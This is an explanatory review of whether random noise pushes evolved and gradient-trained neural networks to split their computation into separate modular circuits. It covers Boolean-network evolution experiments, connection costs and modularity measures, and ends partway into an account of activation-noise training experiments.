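# Does noise lead trained networks to split their computation into separate circuits?

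## The claim, and how noise and separate circuits are defined

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes the numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed function to the sum. The result is the unit's activation. Training finds the weights, usually by gradient descent. A computer starts with random weights, measures the network's error on a set of examples as a single number, the loss, and changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats the last two steps many thousands of times.

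A trained network's weights implement a computation that performs the task but that nobody designed. A circuit is a set of connected units that together carry out one identifiable part of that computation. Some tasks are modular, meaning that they consist of independent parts. For example, a task might have four outputs that each depend only on their own input. A network can perform a modular task with one circuit per part and little or no exchange between circuits, which is called factorisation. It can also process all the parts through the same units and separate the results at the end.

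Some researchers propose that noise, meaning random error inside the network, pushes networks towards factorisation, the splitting of computation into separate circuits. McCourt, Fiete and Chuang (2023), in *Noisy dynamical systems evolve error correcting codes and modularity*, evolved simulated networks of on–off units under random errors and found that networks facing a task with several parts tended to become modular. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, found the same effect under gradient descent, but only for some kinds of noise. The proposed explanation is that an error in one circuit cannot harm another if no connection leads there. *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence* (Salatiello, 2026), a review covering engineering and the brain, also says that sparse links between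 modules help contain local failures.

### Copying two inputs to two outputs

The argument depends on noise. A simple example is a network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, whose task is to copy its inputs, so that y₁ = x₁ and y₂ = x₂. It has no nonlinear activation functions or biases, so each layer is just a weight matrix.

The separated solution gives each input its own hidden unit, h₁ = x₁ and h₂ = x₂, and each output reads one of them. A mixed solution uses the sum and the difference:

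h₁ = x₁ + x₂, h₂ = x₁ − x₂

y₁ = (h₁ + h₂)/2, y₂ = (h₁ − h₂)/2

With inputs 3 and 5, the hidden units hold 8 and −2, and the outputs are 3 and 5. Both networks copy their inputs perfectly, so both have zero loss.

Sums and differences are only one of many mixtures that work. If W₁ is the table of first-layer weights and W₂ that of the second, the task requires only that W₂W₁ = I, where I is the table that leaves its input unchanged. Any invertible W₁ works, because the second layer can be its inverse. W₁ has four free numbers, and a separated solution needs two particular ones to be exactly zero. Gradient descent from a random start will practically never reach such a solution, since the loss is just as low for the mixed solutions around it. Qian and colleagues observe that in larger networks, too, early layers can mix the inputs arbitrarily and later layers can undo the mixing, and that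 modular solutions are a vanishingly small fraction of all solutions.

Networks with nonlinear units can still have mixed solutions. Many networks use the ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If the inputs stay between −2 and 2, a bias of 4 on each hidden unit keeps every sum from going negative, so the ReLU has no effect, and the output layer can subtract the added constant. A task that applies a nonlinear function to each input as well as copying it leaves less freedom, because the network must apply the right function to the right quantity, but a network with spare units and layers still has many mixed solutions.

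In the mixed network, input x₂ reaches output y₁ by two routes with opposite signs, and its effect disappears only because the two contributions cancel exactly. Random error in a hidden unit reaches both outputs, and how much it harms performance depends on the kind of noise.

### Three claims

The question covers at least three claims that are easy to confuse, and evidence for one may not support the others. For example, even if separate circuits would cope better with noise, noise may not be the reason networks have them.

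The robustness claim is that a factored network loses less performance under noise than a mixed network that computes the same function. A test of this claim has to add the same noise to two networks that perform equally well without it. It also has to account for differences in connection count and weight size, because a factored network often has fewer connections or smaller weights than a mixed one, and either could make it more robust regardless of its layout.

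The training claim is that training or evolution under noise finds factored networks where noise-free training does not. Testing it requires repeated runs from different random starts, with only the noise differing between conditions. This claim could be false even if the robustness claim is true. A network might withstand noise in another way, such as by averaging several copies of a signal, or the search might get stuck before it reaches a factored network.

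The explanation claim is that when networks trained in the ordinary way contain separate circuits, noise is the reason. Much more has to be true for this claim to hold. Such networks must actually have separate circuits, noise of a suitable kind must act on them during ordinary training, and removing only that noise must weaken the separation. Noise must also explain the separation better than rival causes do.

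There is decent evidence for the separation itself. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, studied six language models of 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning. For each task they identified the 0.1 per cent of units that contributed most to the answer. Two tasks from the same domain shared on average 12.9 per cent of these units, compared with 3.0 per cent for two tasks from different domains. Overwriting the activations of one task's units cut accuracy by 25.9 per cent on other tasks in its domain and by 2.5 per cent on tasks from other domains.

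Han and colleagues suggest that interference causes the separation. A language model often has to parse a sentence and reason about its content at the same time, and overlapping codes for the two tasks would interfere with each other. During learning, a weight change that helps one kind of reasoning could also harm another. Neither kind of interference requires random error inside the units. This explanation is an interpretation, because they measured the separation in trained models and did not vary its possible causes.

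Li and Li (2026), in *Pre-carved Niches*, compare this interference account with one in which the final partition is an accident of noise early in training. On the accident account, noise determines which partition a network ends up with, whereas on the robustness proposal, noise steadily pushes the network towards having one. Li and Li trained a model of 410 million parameters from scratch and measured the overlap between tasks at every step. Two closely related grammar tasks already shared units at about 3.6 times the baseline before the first weight update, when the weights were still random. That counts against both accounts as complete explanations, though the result comes from one small model and from two variants of a single grammatical construction, whose sentences may well activate the same units in any network.

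The explanation claim matters most to interpretability, the study of how trained networks produce their outputs. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the aim as decomposing a network and studying its parts in isolation. Analysts break the network into parts, form hypotheses about what each part does, and test them. The first step is hard because single units respond to several unrelated things and some representations seem to span more than one layer, so the obvious parts are poor ones. If networks contain circuits that exchange little information, an analyst can examine one at a time and combine the findings. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, see this benefit in modular systems. Most of the networks people want to understand were trained in the ordinary way, and if the explanation claim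 is true, analysts would know where to expect separable parts. If only the training claim holds, developers would have to add noise on purpose to get them.

### Kinds of noise

"Noise" covers several things that enter a network at different places, and only some of them occur in ordinary training.

| Kind of noise | Where the error enters | In ordinary training? |
|---|---|---|
| Input noise | The numbers fed to the first layer | Sometimes, as when developers distort training images |
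| Weight noise | Connection strengths, while the network computes | Rarely |
| Bit flips | The on–off states of logical units | No |
| Additive noise | Activations, by an amount unrelated to their size | Rarely |
| Activity-dependent noise | Activations, more where they are large | Only as small rounding errors |
| Dropout | Randomly chosen activations, which become zero | In many image classifiers, seldom in large language models |
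| Sampling noise | The weight updates | Almost always |

Input noise does not favor separate circuits in the copying task. If a network copies exactly, its output y₁ does not depend on x₂, even if the two signals mix inside the network, so any error in x₂ cancels out of y₁ along with x₂ itself. Only noise that arises inside the network, after the signals mix, can disrupt this cancellation.

Weight noise arises inside the network. If each incoming weight of a unit has an independent random error of variance σ², the error in the unit's summed input has variance σ² times the sum of the squared incoming activations, so the noise grows with activity in the layer below.

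Bit flips are a form of noise used in Boolean networks, where each unit is either 0 or 1 and a table of rules determines its next state. McCourt and colleagues computed each unit's new state from the rules, then flipped it with a probability of about 1%, independently of the other units. A unit is as likely to flip from 0 as from 1, so this noise does not grow with activity.

For units with graded activations, Qian and colleagues put the main cases into one formula. A unit with activation h receives a random error η with mean zero and variance

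⟨η²⟩ = σ²|h|^α

where the angle brackets denote an average over many draws, σ sets the overall strength and α sets how the noise depends on activity. With α = 0 the noise is additive. With α = 1 its variance grows in proportion to the activation, roughly as it does in the firing of many biological neurons, which is why this case bears the name Poisson-like. With α = 2 the noise is multiplicative: its typical size is a fixed percentage of the activation. At σ = 0.1, the strength in their main experiments, additive noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in every unit. A unit with activation 4 has a standard deviation of 0.2 under Poisson-like noise and 0.4 under multiplicative noise; for a unit at 0.25 the figures are 0.05 and 0.025. A silent unit suffers no activity-dependent noise at all.

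Dropout fits the same formula. Setting an activation h to zero with probability p is the same as adding an error of −h with probability p and no error otherwise. The mean square of that error is ph², so it grows with the square of the activation, as multiplicative noise does. Dropout also removes a unit's whole output at once, which favours backup copies that can be mistaken for modules.

Dropout can support the explanation claim only for networks trained with it. It was long standard in image classifiers. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) report in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* that developers of large language models leave it out, because a model that sees its training text only once hardly overfits. The smaller language models they tested did better on later tasks when trained without dropout. If the six models that Han and colleagues studied were also trained without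 it, dropout cannot explain their separate groups of units.

The noise left in such models is mainly sampling noise. Gradient descent usually estimates the slope of the loss from a small random batch of examples, so each update points slightly the wrong way. This error affects the path the weights take through training. At any given moment, the network still computes its outputs from its current weights with no random error in the units, so separate circuits would have no such error to contain. Sampling noise may shape the network's structure, but only by some other mechanism. Rounding is the one small source of error in the units. In bf16, a 16-bit number format common in training, it can change each stored activation by up to about 0.4 per cent. This error grows with the activation, but it is far below the 10 per cent that Qian and colleagues used.

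### What factorisation is not

A sparse network, in which few connections have nonzero weights, need not split into separate circuits. For example, if four hidden units compute x₁ + x₂, x₂ + x₃, x₃ + x₄ and x₄, nine of the sixteen possible connections are missing, but the rest link all four inputs in a chain. Conversely, a network can have two separate circuits that are each densely connected inside. When Qian and colleagues penalised the absolute size of the weights while training a network to copy four inputs, it became sparse but not modular.

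Redundancy means that several units carry the same information, so losing one does little harm. Three units that each hold x₁ + x₂ are redundant, and each is mixed.

Functional specialisation is harder to distinguish from a split into separate circuits. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) uses the term when a function consistently recruits only one part of a system, and calls only very pronounced cases "modular". Suppose group A contributes only to output y₁ but takes half its input from group B, which contributes to y₂. Group A is specialised, since damaging it impairs only y₁. The computation has still not split, because damaging B impairs both outputs.

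In a disentangled representation, each unit of a layer follows a single independent factor of the input. This describes the activity in only one layer, so a network can have a perfectly disentangled layer and still mix the factors in later computation. For example, a network could hold x₁ and x₂ in separate units of its first hidden layer, add and subtract them in the next layer, and recover them at the output.

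A harder case depends on what counts as a part. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) argue in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* that two functions can occupy separate directions in the space of activations even when every unit takes part in both. In the mixed copying network, for example, the hidden activity is x₁ times the direction (1, 1) plus x₂ times the direction (1, −1). Deleting everything along (1, 1) removes y₁, but the network still copies x₂ perfectly.

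Saha and colleagues found this in networks trained on eleven cognitive tasks. They looked for a double dissociation, in which removing one part impairs one task and spares another, and removing a second part does the opposite. For a pair of unrelated tasks, networks with tanh units, a common type whose output levels off for large inputs, scored 0.00 on their index of this effect when the parts had to be groups of units. The score rose to 0.37 when the parts could be any perpendicular sets of directions. For the question about noise, however, the relevant kind of separation is into units. Independent error in a single unit of the mixed copying network falls half along (1, 1) and half along (1, −1), so separate directions do not keep it out of either function.

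### Measuring separation from the weights

To measure separation without knowing what the circuits do, researchers usually treat the network as a graph in which units are nodes and the absolute value of a weight is the strength of the link. A module is a group of units with strong links to each other and weak links to the rest. Three measures of this separation are common.

The modularity score Q compares the links inside groups with what chance would give. For each group g, let e be the share of all link weight that lies inside it and a the share of all link ends that belong to its units. If links formed at random between those ends, a share a² would fall inside the group, so

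Q = Σ (e − a²)

with the sum running over the groups. For k groups of equal size Q cannot exceed 1 − 1/k, which makes 0.5 the ceiling for two groups. Researchers also apply the formula to similarities between units' activity in place of weights.

The n-cut, or normalised cut, measures how strongly groups of units are linked to each other. A unit's degree is the total weight of its links, and a group's volume is the sum of its units' degrees. The n-cut is the link weight leaving each group divided by that group's volume, summed over all groups. A value of zero means the groups are completely separate. Typical values depend on the number of groups. Filan and colleagues divided their networks into twelve, and a random division into twelve equal groups sends about eleven twelfths of each group's links outside it, so values around 10 or 11 are normal for untrained networks. They also shuffled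 the weights within each layer of a trained network and calculated the n-cut again, because an uneven spread of large and small weights can by itself make a graph easier to divide.

Both scores can be calculated by hand for the two inputs and two hidden units of the copying network. The links from x₁ to h₁ and from x₂ to h₂ have weight 1, and the cross links from x₁ to h₂ and from x₂ to h₁ have weight c. One group contains x₁ and h₁, and the other contains x₂ and h₂. Every unit has degree 1 + c, so each group has volume 2(1 + c), and links of total weight 2c leave each group. The n-cut is therefore 2c/(1 + c). Links within the groups make up 1/(1 + c) of the total link weight, and the expected share is one half, so Q = 1/(1 + c) − 1/2.

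| Cross weight c | n-cut | Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 |

The bottom row includes the sum-and-difference network, whose weights all have absolute size 1.

The eigengap is a gap between eigenvalues of a matrix called the graph Laplacian. The normalised version is I − D⁻¹A, where A is the table of link strengths and D is the diagonal matrix of degrees. It has one zero eigenvalue for each disconnected piece of the graph, and near-zero eigenvalues for pieces that are almost disconnected. A large jump after the k-th smallest eigenvalue therefore indicates k modules. Qian and colleagues apply this to one layer at a time, with links that measure similarity, so two units have a strong link if they draw on the same inputs. If two of four hidden units read x₁ and the other two read x₂, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 1, 1, with the jump after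 the second. If all four read both inputs equally, the eigenvalues are 0, 1, 1, 1, which indicates a single module.

### Why a structural score is not enough

When computed from weights, all three measures leave out what the units do with their inputs. Two unconnected copies of the same circuit would reach Q = 0.5, the maximum for two groups, even though they do the same job. *Clustering units in neural networks* (Lange, Rolnick and Kording, 2022) warns that a module in this graph sense differs in important ways from a module in engineering, which solves its own sub-problem.

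Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, measured how much the two senses can differ. They built networks from two groups of 100 units, gave each group an image of one handwritten digit, and trained the whole network to return one digit or the other depending on whether the two had the same parity (both odd or both even). The only information each group needs from the other is whether the other's digit is odd or even. A fraction p of the possible links between the groups was present, which fixes Q at (1 − p)/(2(1 + p)), the same expression as in the four-unit example with p in place of c. At Q = 0.35, the groups showed little or no specialisation in their own digit. On two of three functional measures, specialisation began to appear only above Q = 0.49, where p is below 0.01.

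This is less strange given that, with 100 units on each side, one per cent of the possible links is still 100 connections in each direction, and the message needs only one bit. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, repeated the test with groups of 25 units and again found only weak specialisation in networks with Q above 0.4. These are small networks on an artificial task, and the experimenters imposed the structure, so the thresholds may not apply to modules that form during training. But the results do show that a moderately high Q is not enough to infer a division of labour.

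Measuring activity instead of weights helps, but the groups then depend on which aspect of activity is measured. Lange and colleagues grouped the units of 249 small digit classifiers by how they respond to inputs, and then by how they affect the output. The two groupings matched poorly, even within the same layer of the same network, so units that respond to the same things don't necessarily do the same job. Showing that two groups do different jobs requires disabling each in turn and checking which outputs get worse.

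## Networks evolved under noise

The idea that noise produces modules comes from evolutionary biologists' attempts to explain why modules are so common in living things. Metabolic pathways, gene networks and animal brains all contain groups with many links inside them and few between them. This structure makes an organism easier to improve, because a mutation can change one group without disrupting the others. But this advantage appears only over many generations, and Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, argue that selection for such a delayed benefit may be too weak to explain how common modules are. Biologists have proposed several other causes, including noise.

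Researchers compare these causes by simulating evolution. A computer generates a population of random networks and scores each one on a task to measure its fitness. It copies the fittest networks, makes random changes (mutations) to the copies, and repeats this for thousands of generations. Unlike gradient descent, this procedure never calculates which changes would improve fitness.

When networks evolve on a fixed task and only performance counts, they usually end up non-modular, even if the task has clear parts. In *Facilitated Variation* (2008), logic circuits that had to combine two XORs (an XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is 1) with an OR evolved a non-modular design. Alon's textbook chapter *Modularity* gives two reasons: modular structures are far rarer than non-modular ones, and they usually do a given task less well. The copying network with two inputs illustrates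 the rarity, since almost all of its solutions mix the inputs.

### Causes other than noise

In 2005 Kashtan and Alon proposed that modules evolve when goals change but keep the same subgoals. In one of their tasks, a network saw a "retina" of eight pixels, four on each side. The goal alternated between reporting whether both halves contained a pattern of interest and reporting whether either half did. A network with a separate detector for each half has to change only its last step at each switch. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues built an exactly solvable model of this process (*An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, 2009) and used it to explain why such goal changes can also make evolution much faster.

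The effect is fragile. *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* notes that it appears only at certain rates of change and not in some types of network. In 2022 a team of AI safety researchers tried to reproduce the retina experiment and published the results on an online forum. Their networks were not modular under either fixed or changing goals, at any mutation rate or population size they tried. They used a simpler selection rule than the original experiment, so this was not an exact replication. The team suspected that switching repeatedly between the same two goals favours networks tuned to that switch, which need not be modular.

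Clune and colleagues kept the goal of the retina task fixed and penalised connections instead. Selection rewarded only accuracy in one set of runs, and in the other it also favoured networks with a lower summed squared length of connections, although this penalty affected only about a quarter of selection decisions. After 25,000 generations, the modularity score Q was 0.42 with the penalty and 0.18 without it. The best division of the network into two groups separated the left inputs from the right in 56 per cent of the runs with the penalty and in none of the runs without it. The networks evolved with the penalty were also slightly more accurate. Penalising the number of connections instead of their length gave similar results.

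To find out why selecting for accuracy alone does not produce modules, Clune and colleagues searched for the most accurate network at each combination of connection cost and modularity. They found perfectly accurate networks at nearly every combination, including many with high connection cost and low modularity. Selection for accuracy alone therefore does not push networks towards modularity. However, the perfectly accurate networks with the lowest connection costs were all highly modular, so adding selection for low connection cost pushes the population towards them.

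The penalty on connections raised Q even on a task without separate parts, in which the network had to report whether any four of the eight pixels were on. The increase was smaller than on the retina task, but it means that a high Q can result from having few connections, even if the groups match nothing in the task. A match between the groups and the task's known parts is better evidence of separate circuits. Clune and colleagues found such a match on a task made of five unrelated XORs. Nearly every run with the penalty produced a module for each XOR, and almost no run without it did.

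Another explanation is specialisation. Espinosa-Soto and Wagner (2010) simulated networks of genes that switch each other on and off, and selected them for the ability to settle into more than one stable pattern of activity, with some genes the same in each pattern and others different. If genes 1 to 5 must have the same activity in two patterns while genes 6 to 10 must differ, a link from the second group to the first would push genes 1 to 5 in a different direction in each pattern, so selection removes such links. This does not require the environment to change. The result may depend on details of the model, though. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* (2015) reports a related model in which modularity did not increase under any combination of settings, even when only half of the genes had to alternate between patterns.

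These rival causes complicate any experiment on noise. If the goals change during the run, that change could produce the modules. If noise merely reduces the number of connections, a penalty on connections could have the same effect.

### Noise in the weights, and noise combined with changing goals

Høverstad (2011), in *Noise and the Evolution of Neural Network Modularity*, added noise to the connection weights of small neural networks, so each network had to work with weights slightly different from those its genes specified. *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* describes this as noise in the mapping from genotype (the genes) to phenotype (the organism they produce). Modularity did not require changing goals. McCourt and colleagues cite this work as a rare earlier case in which noise alone led to modules.

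Weight noise acts much like a connection cost, because every connection adds error to the unit that receives it, whatever the size of the weight. If the error in each weight has variance σ², a unit with eight inputs of size 1 has an error variance of 8σ². If only four of those inputs matter for its task, deleting the other four connections halves the variance. Setting their weights to zero would not help if the connections still received noise. Mutations that delete connections can therefore reduce the error directly, and connections to irrelevant inputs are the ones a network can lose without harming its performance.

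Simulations published in 2014 exposed networks to changing goals and several sources of noise. They included a linear network that the researchers could analyse mathematically and several nonlinear networks modelled on biological ones. Modules evolved when the goals changed in a modular way and selection also favoured low sensitivity to the noise. In the linear network, selection evened out the sensitivity to the different noise sources, which produced modules that followed the modular structure of the goals. A follow-up model from 2016, in which the nodes suppress noise nonlinearly, also produced modules only under certain conditions, such as goals with modular features or nodes whose output saturates.

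Before 2023, the evidence that noise alone can lead networks to split their computation into separate circuits came from small networks with noisy weights. Noise in the activity of the units acts on the units rather than their connections, so it affects a unit regardless of how many connections the unit has.

### Boolean networks with random bit flips

McCourt and colleagues studied this second kind of noise, with fixed goals. They used Boolean networks, which biologists developed as simple models of gene regulation. In the AND experiments, each on–off unit, or node, took input from at most three others and flipped with a probability p of about 0.01 after every update. In a network of eight nodes, at least one node flips in about 8 per cent of steps. Only 45 per cent of ten-step runs have no flips, so a network must tolerate flips to work reliably.

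The simplest tasks were AND and XOR. For AND, two input nodes start with the input values and all other nodes start at 0. The network runs for several steps, and a designated output node must end up at 1 if both inputs were 1, and at 0 otherwise. The number of steps varies slightly from run to run, so the network must hold its answer rather than reach it only briefly.

The last step is free of noise, a convention from the theory of fault-tolerant computing, where it serves as a decoding step. If the last step were noisy, random flips would make the output node wrong about 1 per cent of the time even in a perfect network. With a noiseless last step, the output node can combine several other nodes without error, so the final answer can be more reliable than any single node.

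Selection used only the logical error rate, which is the probability that the final output is wrong, averaged over the possible inputs and many runs with different noise. The score included no reward for modules or any kind of code, and no penalty for connections. McCourt and colleagues also tried breeding, which splices two parent networks together, but it worked hardly any better than mutation alone.

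They ran 150 populations from random starts and included all of them in the results. More than 80 per cent of the final networks had a logical error rate below p, the probability of a single flip, and the median rate was almost ten times lower than p. This is surprisingly consistent for a random search, since each run tried only about 10⁸ of the roughly 10⁴⁰ possible eight-node networks.

The networks tolerated noise by using error-correcting codes. An error-correcting code represents each message by a pattern, called a codeword, chosen so that a damaged pattern still resembles the right codeword more than any other. The usual measure of resemblance is the Hamming distance, the number of positions in which two patterns differ. A typical AND network represented the answer 0 by one pattern across all eight nodes and the answer 1 by the same pattern with every node flipped, which gives the maximum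 distance of eight. When noise flipped a node, the network returned to the codeword within a step or two. XOR networks usually reached a distance of seven and needed nodes with inputs from up to four others to reach low error rates in a comparable time.

McCourt and colleagues explain this consistency with a second benefit of such codes, which protect against mutations as well as random flips. They took networks that compute AND perfectly without noise and counted how many of all possible mutations were lethal, meaning that the mutated network no longer did so. In networks without an error-correcting code, most mutations were lethal. In networks with one, only a small percentage were, and these networks survived three mutations in a row as often as the others survived one. The share of lethal mutations also fell as the logical error rate fell. A population with a weak code can therefore try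 more changes without losing its function, which makes it easier to find a better code.

This process needs noise to start, because without noise there is no reason to have even a weak code. *Shaping Robust System through Evolution* (2008) had already reported a similar dependence in a model of gene expression, where networks became robust to mutation only if gene expression was noisy enough.

All of this concerns redundancy. The data on lethal mutations come from networks that compute a single AND, which have little visible structure, as one would expect for a task with only one part. These data explain why evolution finds codes that resist noise, but not yet why those codes should sit in separate circuits.

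### Tasks with two answers

The evidence on separate circuits comes from tasks that combine two ANDs. McCourt and colleagues used three versions, which differ in how closely the two answers are related.

| Task | What the network computes | Layout evolved under noise | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | Two ANDs with separate inputs | Two groups with no connection between them | One per group |
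| Shared | Two ANDs with one input in common | Two groups, linked only to pass on the common input | One per group, with equal numbers of nodes |
| Sequential | An AND whose result feeds into a second AND | Connections that follow the order of the computation | One code spread over the network |

On the parallel task, the separation was complete. Each group contained one pair of inputs and the corresponding output, and Q was the highest possible for such a division. When McCourt and colleagues repeated the experiment without noise and left every other setting the same, the resulting networks looked like random graphs.

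This control is the best part of the experiment because the two conditions differed only in noise. The goals never changed, so changing goals cannot explain the modules. The comparison supports the training claim for networks trained by evolution, but the strength of the effect is less clear. For the single AND and XOR, McCourt and colleagues report the spread of error rates over all 150 populations. For the combined tasks, they show examples of evolved networks without a distribution of Q, so the share of runs that end in clean separation is unknown.

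The experiment also does not show whether separate circuits themselves make a network more robust to noise. Networks that evolve under noise acquire separate circuits and error-correcting codes at the same time, and either could reduce the error rate. A direct test would compare two networks with equally good codes, one with connections between the circuits and one without.

The sequential task is an exception, because noise there favoured a code that mixes the two answers. If the first AND gives 0, the second must give 0 too, which leaves three possible combinations of answers instead of four. Suppose a network has 12 nodes and stores each combination as a pattern of node states, called a codeword. If two modules of six nodes each hold one answer, codewords for combinations that differ in only one answer differ at six nodes. A code can correct any set of errors smaller than half the distance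 between its codewords, so this one can always correct two flips. A code spread over all 12 nodes can make every pair of codewords differ at eight nodes, which is enough to correct three flips. The three codewords can't all be further apart than that, because each node has only two states and so can differ in at most two of the three pairs.

McCourt and colleagues give essentially this reason, saying that separate memory modules would be inefficient with three answers. But distance alone cannot explain why the parallel task, with its four combinations, did produce modules. A network can store the first answer, a, in four nodes, the second answer, b, in another four, and a ⊕ b (which is 1 if the answers differ) in the last four. Any two of the four codewords then differ in two of the three blocks, which again gives a distance of eight. Separate modules give a distance of six, so the mixed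 code is better if judged only as a way to store information.

The difference is probably that the network has to correct its own errors, using noisy nodes that each read only a few others. A node that holds a can check its value by reading another copy of a, which is wrong with probability p. It can also work out a from one copy of b and one copy of a ⊕ b, but this uses two connections instead of one, and an error in either copy gives the wrong result, which happens with probability of about 2p. When each node can read at most three others, three plain copies of a are therefore more useful. Codes that mix values, as a ⊕ b does, are more useful where the decoder can read many units at once. This may be the case in the brain, where grid cells seem to encode an animal's position in an efficient error-correcting code.

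### Is noise a hidden connection cost?

As a general explanation for the modules, McCourt and colleagues hypothesize that noise penalizes larger networks. More connections allow errors to spread further and faster, and more nodes mean more parts that can fail. If this is the only effect of noise, it acts as an indirect connection cost. The experiment would then be another demonstration of what Clune and colleagues had shown without noise, and any other pressure against connections would produce modules just as well.

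A single node shows that the two pressures differ. Suppose a node has to hold the answer a, and each node it reads is wrong with probability p = 0.01. It could copy one node that holds a, take a majority vote of three nodes that hold a, or take a majority vote of two nodes that hold a and one node from the other circuit, which holds b. Assume b is 0 and 1 equally often, whatever the value of a.

| What the node reads | Error without noise | Error with p = 0.01 |
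|---|---|---|
| One copy of a | 0 | 0.0100 |
| Three copies of a | 0 | 0.0003 |
| Two copies of a and one of b | 0 | 0.0100 |

The vote over three copies fails only if at least two are wrong, which has a probability of about 3p². In the last row, *b* differs from *a* in half of the cases. The two copies of *a* can then outvote *b* only if both are right, so the vote fails with a probability of about 2p. In the other half, *b* agrees with *a* and the vote almost never fails, so the overall probability of failure is about p.

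Without noise, the connection to the other circuit does no harm, because two correct copies of *a* always win the vote. Selection therefore doesn't remove such connections, and mutation can scatter them freely. This fits the random-looking graphs in the noise-free control. With noise, the same connection makes the node wrong more than thirty times as often as a third copy of *a* would.

A connection cost would penalize the last two nodes equally, since each reads three others, and would favor the first node over both. Selection under noise instead favors the second node, because it works against only those connections that bring in irrelevant information and favors those that bring in another copy of something the node needs.

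The evolved networks fit this explanation better than they fit a penalty on size. An AND needs only two inputs and an output, but the evolved networks spread the answer over all eight of their nodes. XOR networks needed more connections per node to resist noise well. In other simulations of Boolean networks, modeling gene regulation under noise, strong enough selection replaced a random layout with a small core that was more densely connected than the rest and did the regulating.

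One of McCourt and colleagues' results looks like a penalty on size. They started with random networks that already computed a function of six bits without noise, then evolved them under noise. In the example they show, two nodes ended up clearly separated from the others, and many nodes dropped out of the network. They suggest that the lost nodes contributed nothing and only added places where noise could act. This agrees with the calculation above if "size" means the number of irrelevant parts.

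None of this proves that the modules in the parallel task arose because they contain errors. McCourt and colleagues did not run noise-free networks with a connection cost for comparison, or vary the noise while keeping the number of connections fixed. If noisy networks with a fixed number of connections still separated, a hidden connection cost could not be the reason. The structure inside each module could also help distinguish the two pressures, because a connection cost should leave it as sparse as the task allows, while noise should fill it with redundant connections.

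A reader of the 2022 forum project suggested that noise inside the network, as distinct from noise in the inputs, could also cause modularity. The reader argued that local noise could push every part of a model towards modules, at all scales. This would be similar to a connection cost, since a suitable kind of noise penalizes a unit for receiving information from many others. The reader also warned that noise might harm modular solutions less than tangled ones without making the modular ones any easier for training to find.

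### From mutation to gradient descent

That warning describes something that happens in simulated evolution. *Can computational efficiency alone drive the evolution of modularity in neural networks?* (Tosh, 2016) studied noise-free networks with 96 inputs, 48 hidden units and one output. In earlier work with networks of this size, a fixed modular layout had performed better than two non-modular ones. Tosh let mutations switch individual connections between the inputs and the hidden units on and off, so that a modular layout could evolve, but after 10,000 generations the networks were no more modular than randomly rewired versions of themselves.

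The search had got stuck at non-modular solutions that no small change could improve. Tosh obtained the same result with larger networks, other mutation rates, a different task, and networks that started with no connections in the evolving layer. Modules did appear viable when a single mutation could duplicate part of the network. Whether a search finds a modular network therefore depends on the steps it can take as well as on how good that network is.

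A mutation in the Boolean experiment can delete a connection in a single step, whereas gradient descent can only shrink it gradually, so something has to keep pushing an unwanted weight down even when it is already small. But gradient descent does not depend on a lucky change. If noise makes a connection between two circuits harmful, the slope of the average loss indicates which way to change its weight.

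The argument about lethal mutations does not carry over directly to gradient descent either. In evolution, a network that tolerates mutations has more descendants that still work, and those descendants explore further. Gradient descent has no population or descendants. The closest equivalent is a solution whose loss rises only slowly when its weights change. A search that moves randomly is more likely to find such a solution and less likely to leave it. In early tests on the retina task, the 2022 forum team found signs that modular solutions have this property. If that is true more generally, gradient descent could favour modules even without noise in the units.

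These experiments are also limited to small networks. McCourt and colleagues simulated trillions of networks, using several months of computing time on graphics processors, to study organisms with around eight nodes, and they considered much larger ones out of reach. With so few nodes, deleting a handful of connections can split a tangled network into two separate circuits. In a network with thousands of units, the same split requires deleting millions of connections, and random mutation would take far too long to find it.

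The most important difference may be in the units. A Boolean node can only be 0 or 1, so it fully restores a slightly damaged signal whenever the vote comes out right, but it cannot make its signal stronger. Graded units, like those in most artificial neural networks, pass small errors on, but they can also increase their activations until a random error of fixed size hardly matters. A network with activations that large does not need to separate its circuits. The Boolean result therefore does not settle how noise affects a network trained by gradient descent, which Qian and colleagues later tested with graded units.

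## Networks trained by gradient descent with noisy activations

Qian and colleagues tested whether networks of graded units also split into separate circuits under noise. They again used a fixed task with independent parts, but trained the networks with gradient descent instead of mutation and selection.

### The task, the network and the noise

The task has four inputs and four outputs, and each output is a nonlinear function of one input: y₁ = f₁(x₁), y₂ = f₂(x₂), and so on. Qian and colleagues generated the four functions at random and drew each input independently from the range −2 to 2. The network has to learn from examples which input matters for which output.

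The network has three hidden layers of 32 leaky ReLU units, which leave positive inputs unchanged and multiply negative ones by 0.1. Every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, giving 2,304 weights in all. If the network split into four equal pathways, with eight units each per layer, only 576 of those weights would lie inside a pathway. Gradient descent would have to bring the other 1,728 close to zero, and the loss alone does not favor this.

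During training, each activation h receives a fresh random error from a bell curve with variance σ²|h|^α, where σ is 0.1 and α is 0 for additive, 1 for Poisson-like and 2 for multiplicative noise. The next layer's activations are

h′ = φ[W(h + η) + b]

where h holds the activations of one layer, η their errors, W and b the weights and biases, and φ the leaky ReLU.

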